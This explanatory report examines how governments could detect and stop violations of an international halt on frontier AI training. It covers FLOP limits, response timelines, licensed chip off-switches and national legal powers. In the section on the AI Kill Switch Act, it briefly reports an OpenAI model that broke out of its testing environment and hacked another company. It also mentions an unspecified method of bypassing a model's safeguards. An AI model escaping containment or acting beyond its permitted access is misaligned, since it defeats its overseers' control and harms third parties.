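# Testing enforcement readiness before frontier AI training resumes

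## What is a halt on frontier AI training, and how would it end?

A halt on frontier AI training, also called a moratorium or a pause, stops developers from training AI systems above a set size. Governments either agree on the halt with each other or impose it. Such a halt leaves existing systems in use. Frontier systems are the most capable of their day. During training, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model does well on the data or tasks that its developers give it.

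Governments have never stopped frontier training in this way, so the only guides to how a halt would work are drafts. A detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress, possibly for decades, toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the halt would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not exist.

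### Why the limit counts operations

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform from start to finish. One such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

The speed in this product is the speed the chips actually reach, which is usually well below the maker's figure. A training limit caps this total. Similarly, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the yield of American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

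Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. A rule that applies only after training comes too late if the aim is to keep the system from existing. A developer can, however, estimate in advance how many operations training will take. Frontier training also requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which give inspectors something physical to look for.

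FLOP is still only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that developers need about a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability. After two years at that rate, a run of a given size would produce what had earlier taken nine times as many operations. A single invention can cut the requirement faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training, and it lets officials change the limits. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further advances could weaken it.

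### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft sets rules for training runs based on how much compute they use. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run before it starts, submit the training code, give supervised access to the data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and officials can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

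A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Developers have released many of these models openly, so governments cannot recall them but can try to prevent large modifications.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main limit below the compute used to train many existing models, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because a low limit leaves a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

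A second rule covers hardware, measured in H100-equivalents (one is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). Any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters. Private owners could keep their chips, though owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

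The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 990 trillion useful operations a second, half its peak speed in a low-precision format. Sixteen such chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored band but would find the forbidden one impractical. The table extends the same arithmetic to larger clusters. Those added times are illustrative and ignore the efficiency developers lose when they connect many chips. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

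| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

The clusters that are easiest to find could also break the limit fastest. An operator with 100,000 chips, in a building that every intelligence service already knows about, could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon. That would not be a catastrophe in itself, because the limit is set below the level expected to be dangerous. But the operator could complete a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days, and other governments would have to notice, decide and act within that time.

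Two bodies would run the system. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body beneath it would track chips, coordinate inspections and maintain the technical definitions. The head of the technical body could change the training limits at once if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

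### Verification, enforcement and readiness

Verification means checking whether a party is following the rules. In the MIRI draft, it includes registers of chips, on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, interviews with researchers, and reruns of declared computing jobs to confirm the declarations were true. National intelligence agencies would also make their own checks.

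Enforcement is what governments do to stop and penalise a violation once they know of it. Scher and colleagues distinguish it from verification, noting that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent open ones. If a government expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden run in a declared data centre, verification has worked, because everyone knows about the run, but the training continues. For such cases the draft relies on pressure that starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate, in an emergency, to cyber or military action.

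Some tools can stop a violation without sanctions or force. The draft mentions chips with a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable them when it cannot verify compliance. An inspector can also refuse to approve a training run. These tools depend on the switch working and the operator obeying the inspector. If either fails, governments need another response.

Enforcement readiness is the demonstrated ability to stop a detected violation in time, with powers, people and plans already in place. It has to be demonstrated because a treaty can list penalties that no official has the legal power to impose, or that would take months to prepare. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce would keep a rogue state from building superintelligence even while AI chips still exist. That is a judgement about how governments would behave,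 and it leaves open whether they could act fast enough.

Officials can test their readiness to enforce a halt before a real violation occurs. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real tasks and communications, but no forces or inspectors move. A field exercise sends people and equipment to a real site, for example to practise a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what they learned and what officials must correct. Certification goes further, requiring a named body to formally find that a stated standard of readiness has been met.

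### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open but suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong research field in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solving its problems over several years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
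- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

Governments might also require progress on unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse before ending the halt. The conditions do not include a tested response to violations. The closest equivalent in MIRI's material is a joint test of verification protocols by the United States and China, suggested as a step toward the treaty. The test would take place before the halt began and would show whether they can detect a violation.

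The omission is understandable because the paper's main concern is whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, which an enforcement drill cannot answer. But enforcement would still be needed after training resumed. If governments let training resume in stages, each stage would have a higher limit than the last, closer to whatever scale turns out to be dangerous. A slow response that did little harm at 10^24 FLOP might do a great deal at a higher limit.

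The draft already allows for such a staged return. The technical body can raise the training limits unless the United States or China objects. It can also authorise particular training runs above those limits for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Fundamental changes require an amendment by consensus of the Executive Council, and the parties would review the whole agreement every three years. A relaxation condition, which must be met before the limit rises, could be attached to any of these decisions.

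A halt could also end without anyone having met a condition for ending it. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, and during that time the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. The agreement could also fail. Scher and colleagues identify two main threats, countries outside the agreement and secret state projects inside it, and say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would hold. They foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that doubted the coalition could stop a cheat would have more reason to abandon the agreement.

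### Where things stand in late 2026

In September 2026 several heads of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called for a slowdown (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Their statements followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that the technology threatened humanity. Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. Even the speed limit would slow progress without halting it.

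The White House answered on 29 September with a one-page pact. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. They accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it has no enforcement mechanism and states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The pact refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Amodei described it as only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

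Governments have talked more with each other but have not agreed to any limit on training. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. The name can mislead because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The arrangement also includes a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

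Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. That week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

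No international halt was in force in early December 2026. In MIRI's sketch of the path to its treaty, secure channels between officials come well before the United States and China negotiate verifiable limits on training. The new incident channel resembles that early step. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

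## What has to happen between detecting a violation and stopping it?

Stopping a detected violation takes six steps. Someone raises an alarm, governments agree on what the evidence shows, they decide what to do, an official issues a legal order, someone physically stops the chips, and inspectors confirm that the chips have stopped. Training continues until the chips stop, so every earlier delay gives the violator more time to train.

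Arms controllers have long treated detecting a violation and stopping it as separate tasks. A 1989 American assessment of START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan (2026) cites the assessment in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival countries. In the MIRI draft, Article X covers intelligence and inspections, Article XI disputes and penalties, and Article XII the use of force.

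### From the alarm to a decision

Evidence of a violation could come from an inspector, a power meter, a whistleblower or a national intelligence agency, but a violation could also go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. They also estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

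Governments may then disagree about the evidence, because many signals have innocent explanations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that classifies computing jobs has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. An accused government could claim that its data centre was running weather forecasts, and the accuser might not want to reveal how it knows otherwise.

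Under Article XI, the accusing state notifies the suspect, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The suspect must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, but Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council calls one, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other governments may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, which could delay the inspection further unless they have already agreed on a list.

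If the suspect uses all the time it is allowed, the full route takes about six days plus the council's decision time, for which the draft sets no deadline. A state with credible information can save five days by requesting an inspection directly under Article X, but it still needs the council's approval.

A council that finds a violation can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats Protective Actions as a last resort, normally taken after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, though a state may skip those steps in an emergency. The state that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

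Most violations by companies should end well before that point. Under Article IV, a government that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it. To do so, its officials need the legal power to order the company to stop, and the company could gain time by challenging the order in court.

### When the suspect has a veto

The United States and China must both agree to every decision of the Executive Council, and the draft has no rule that excludes a suspected country from decisions about its own case. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese training run, China could block the inspection, the finding of a violation and the call for sanctions. The United States could do the same if it were the suspect. The formal procedure therefore works against every country except the two most able to train a dangerous system.

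The accuser would have to act alone. Both countries run their own verification programmes, and the technical body must give them all its information, so the accuser would at least have evidence. It could impose its own sanctions, and Article XII lets a single state take Protective Actions on credible evidence. The council reviews such actions afterwards, but a ruling against the acting state would also need consensus, so a council member could block that too. The parties promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations, but a nuclear-armed state might not keep that promise after its data centre was bombed.

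A related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has different voting rules. It was published to accompany a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can approve a challenge inspection. On matters of substance, the council first seeks consensus, but it votes if it has not reached one after 24 hours. A country suspected of a violation could therefore be outvoted. Washington and Beijing would have to accept in advance that other countries could outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites. Even after such a vote, inspectors would still need the outvoted country to let them in.

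### The procedure against the clock

A response stops a run in time only if

detection delay + response delay < length of the run

The length of the run depends on the number of chips and their speed. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format, or about 400 trillion at 40% use. At that speed, one chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to perform 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long larger clusters would take to complete this run and one a hundred times larger. These times are about 2.5 times as long as those given earlier for clusters of the same size, which assumed a faster, lower-precision format.

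| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Six days of procedure would be fast enough to stop a run on 1,000 chips if somebody noticed it within about three weeks. It would be too slow for a run on 10,000 chips, because the operator would cross the limit of 10^24 FLOP before the suspect government's explanation was due. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force, but the deadlines are too long for a run on 10,000 chips.

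The 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is more worrying, because it goes far beyond the draft's deliberately low limit. It takes about 29 days, so six days of procedure leave about 23 for detection, the council's deliberation, the legal order and the physical stop. That is enough time, provided the council can agree without a long negotiation.

A violation is harder to stop after the training run ends, because a finished model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. During the run, governments only need to stop the chips in one building, but afterwards they need to find every copy and control any hardware that could run it. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

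Gan applies a similar inequality to a longer contest, in which the trailing country secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. The response must come before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, catching up takes the follower 12 months if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two, because its stock of chips keeps growing. A response that was fast enough when the agreement began can therefore become too slow, even if neither side's AI has improved.

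Small response delays matter a good deal in this model. If the leader can respond at once, both countries still gain enough from the agreement to justify the necessary monitoring until month 18.9. A one-month delay brings that date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. Gan's costs and benefits are illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates. The leader responds in the model by restarting its own AI development, which may deter cheating but ends the halt without stopping the violation.

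### The Iranian precedent

Governments moved far more slowly in the closest nuclear case. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. The board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The council demanded in July that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and imposed its first sanctions on 23 December.

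That took four years and four months, long enough for more than fifty consecutive 29-day training runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diplomats, because Britain, France and Germany spent much of the period negotiating and Iran suspended enrichment for part of it. An enrichment programme also takes years to build, so governments had time to talk. But the case shows that years can pass between the first warning and a penalty when states dispute the evidence and need each other's votes.

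The sanctions did not physically stop anything either. The Security Council lifted most of them after a 2015 deal, and they returned in 2025. The physical measures that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents came after the first sanctions. The Stuxnet computer attack destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and Israel and the United States carried out airstrikes in June 2025.

### Ways to stop the chips

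Cutting the power is the simplest method. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator could switch off all the chips in a building from a single point, because the draft requires AI chips to be kept in declared facilities. They regard complete shutdown as reliable in the worst case, but that holds only if the person at the switch cooperates or the police can replace them. Disconnecting the building from the grid may not be enough, since large data centres usually have batteries and generators. Foreign governments cannot cut the power themselves this way if the host government is behind the run.

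Cloud companies can also suspend a customer's account. Ansari rates this method as usable today, but it does not work against a developer who owns the chips, and a suspended customer may find a provider in another country.

A stop built into the chips would depend less on the people in the building. However, a chip's owner can block a remote "off" signal by disconnecting or shielding the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes chips that work only while they hold a current licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a lapsing licence as the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

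In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit controls an essential function of the chip. When the chip starts up, every circuit has an allowance of zero. The circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to a licensing authority. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the function it controls. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100.

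The authority enforces a decision by refusing to renew the licence. The remaining delay is then the time left on the current licence, which officials can limit in advance by choosing how long licences last. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips with two-day licences could perform at most 7 × 10^23 FLOP before they needed new ones, so a refusal would stop them short of 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 within a one-day licence, but it would need 29 such licences in a row to reach 10^26. If licences were very short, a broken connection would also shut down lawful users. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup.

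An expired licence could also slow a chip down instead of shutting it off completely. Ansari describes a scheme in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 29-day run would take about eight years.

Choosing who signs the licences raises the veto problem again. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a rule under which a chip needs a licence from only one of several major states. This protects countries against abuse, because a chip stops only if all the signing states refuse, but it also lets a signing state keep its own illegal run going. Scher and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement, in which a chip needs approval from several parties. Either the United States or China could then stop the other's chips without anyone else's consent, but each would also gain power over the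 other's economy. Ansari expects many states to find that kind of power unacceptable and considers politics rather than engineering the main obstacle to remote shutdown.

The engineering is unfinished too. Ansari considers hardware off-switches plausible but says no working prototypes exist, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four years. Updating the software built into chips would be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that such updates might add licences to existing chips, with renewals delivered on a physical drive. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a well-resourced owner may be able to tamper with the software version.

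American lawmakers are considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where advanced chips are. This could help detect a violation but would not turn the chips off. The act was still a bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A halt that began soon would therefore have to rely on power switches, cloud providers and people at the site.

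### Confirming that the run has stopped

A training run can continue after its data center is shut down, because developers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the last copy on other chips. Inspectors would have to secure those copies as well as the hardware. Article XII does not mention saved models by name. It allows Protective Actions to end when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant assets, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

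The draft is more specific about hardware. If the technical body cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off. Operators must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips count as working ones until officials supervise their destruction.

A government might still report that some chips had gone missing, and nobody could easily tell an accident from a secret transfer. Aarne and Petrie point out that licences would help, because the authority could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences. If the chips really were lost, the refusal would not harm their owner.

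## Which legal powers must be in force beforehand?

An official who orders a company to stop a forbidden training run needs a law that allows the order, and a treaty may not provide one. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that an international obligation does not automatically become law that American courts will enforce. Many governments would have to pass their own laws before they could carry out the MIRI draft.

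A standing authority is a legal power that officials can use without new legislation. Legislatures rarely pass emergency laws within the 2.9 days that 10,000 chips take to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### What the law has to settle

A usable legal power to stop training specifies who may order a stop, what that official must find first, and who must obey. It also sets a deadline, a route to court and a date on which the order lapses. If the statute is vague on any of these points, the company's lawyers can dispute them while training continues.

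The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, answers most of these questions, but it is not law. The table compares its terms with those that a training halt would need. The last column is illustrative.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | Order to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | One named official, with a deputy |
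| On what finding? | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people | Credible evidence that a run has passed the training limit or is about to |
| Against whom? | Companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Anyone who owns, operates or hosts the chips |
| How fast? | No fixed deadline, but the company must confirm compliance "as soon as practicable" | Within hours |
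| What review? | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision within five days; a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days | The same, plus a court hearing within days |
| When does it lapse? | No expiry date | After 30 days, unless a court extends it |

The order stays in force while the company petitions the Secretary, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer in time. Those rules would suit a training halt well, but the rest of the bill deals with systems already in use. It lets the Secretary stop a system from answering users, cut off users' access to it, or shut it down. The bill would not cover a developer in the middle of its first large training run, which has no users and no revenue from the model.

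The bill also requires that something has already gone wrong. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Lieu introduced the bill days after an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another company. But the bill excludes events during "structured testing", and OpenAI's model escaped during an internal evaluation, so lawyers could dispute whether even that incident would count.

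Fines for defying an order would reach $20 million a day. If the same fine applied to training, a company that ignored an order throughout a 29-day run would owe at most $580 million, less than a fifth of the price of 100,000 chips in 2025. The authorities could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry the company more.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government used a standing power to shut off two AI models in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The directive gave no details of the security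 concern behind it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to the R Street Institute, it had done so by midnight, less than seven hours after the directive arrived.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls.

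The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export certain items. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Commerce had often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this order as unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

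The legal basis was weaker than the speed of the response might suggest. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. The other, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never sees the model's parameters or code. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face and thinks it fits the parameters most clearly, but an order limited to the parameters would not have reached ordinary customers.

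No court settled the question. A legal technology company that used the models sued on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce allowed approved organisations to use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Commerce revoked the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. DW reports that it did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the legal technology company then dropped its suit. If Commerce sends another such letter, the same legal doubts will return.

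The episode discussed in *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (Krueger, 2026) is good evidence that an official can sign an order and a company can obey it the same evening, but it is weaker evidence for the larger conclusion in the title. The company chose to comply while disputing the facts, controlled the servers, and lost access to two products rather than a training run that it might never be able to restart. The order also left it free to train other models.

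### Could existing American powers stop a training run?

Export controls cover trade and the transfer of technology, including transfers to foreigners inside the United States. An order like the one in June could bar foreign employees from handling a model's parameters, which would disrupt many AI laboratories, but a company could still train the model with American staff on American chips. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint, which software does not. For a large training run, the chips are such a chokepoint, but export law controls where they go and does little to restrict how an American owner uses them at home.

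The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of many American sanctions, lets the president block or prohibit a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The act could apply to a foreign laboratory that rents American chips. It is much less suited to an American company training with its own money on its own chips, unless the government can identify a foreign interest in the property or the transaction. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", an exception that might cover AI models and their output, according to the Harvard Law Review.

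If a government relies on an emergency power that no court has tested for the purpose, a court may later rule that the power does not cover it, as happened with President Trump's tariffs. In February 2025 he became the first president to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Lower courts ruled against him but paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the act lets the president "regulate" imports, and that the majority found this word does not include the power to tax.

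The tariffs lasted more than a year before the final ruling. A legally doubtful stop order could also outlast a 29-day training run, but a government cannot count on judges to leave it in place. If a judge suspended the order on its second day, the company could resume training. The ruling weakens the legal basis for an outright ban less than for a tariff, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions. However, three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. A company would surely invoke that doctrine against an official who used an old statute to halt frontier training.

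The Defense Production Act of 1950 could give the government more direct control over chips. It lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Commerce Department rules under the act allow directives ordering a company to stop or reduce production of an item. In April 2020 the government used the allocation power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. An official could try to allocate computing capacity away from a forbidden training run, but the act exists mainly to secure supplies, and the government would have to argue that preventing production serves the same purpose. The act's information-gathering power is easier to apply. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress must also renew most of the act periodically,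 so those powers could lapse before officials need them.

Several proposals would give officials a more suitable power:

- A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, as reported by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
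- The SAFE AI Act, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.
- California's governor has recommended a state power to order immediate shutdowns and to cap AI systems' improvement of themselves.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes the last two and notes that neither defines the evidence that would justify an order. None of the four was law in late November 2026. The Sanders bill's aim is the closest to a halt, but a ban on superintelligence still needs a measurable rule that officials can use to decide which training run to stop.

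### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers mostly cover sale and reporting. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The notice could serve as an early warning, though two weeks is about half of the 29-day run. But the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Providers who plan to sell in Europe have some duties during development,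 yet the act gives no express power to stop a training run within days. It would be even harder to apply the act to a developer that kept its model for internal use.

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broad emergency powers that could in principle cover AI training. Ministers can make temporary regulations to prevent or control an emergency, including by prohibiting specified activities. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law must be inadequate. Ministers would have to argue that a training run posed such a threat before anyone knew what the model could do. They did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic, for which Parliament passed a separate law.

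China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research that developers do not offer to the public, so training falls largely outside their scope. Chinese authorities can still press a company to stop without a law written for the case. In November 2020, regulators' intervention led to the suspension of Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Informal pressure may be fast enough, but a treaty partner would have no statute to examine and could not know in advance whether officials would use such pressure against a state-backed project.

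### Treaties that require national laws

Arms controllers have faced this problem before. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, or any of its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids states to do. Each member must also set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections.

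Compliance has been slow and incomplete. The convention took effect in 1997. By the early 2020s, about four-fifths of its 193 members had reported some implementing law, but only about three-fifths had reported laws covering all the basic measures. Even willing countries were slow. The United States joined in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing act until October 1998, and international inspections of its chemical companies did not begin until 2000.

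That American act also shows how a national law can weaken a treaty. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate had separately required officials to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, before any challenge inspection without the owner's consent. A similar condition in an AI agreement could easily conflict with the 24-hour access the MIRI draft requires.

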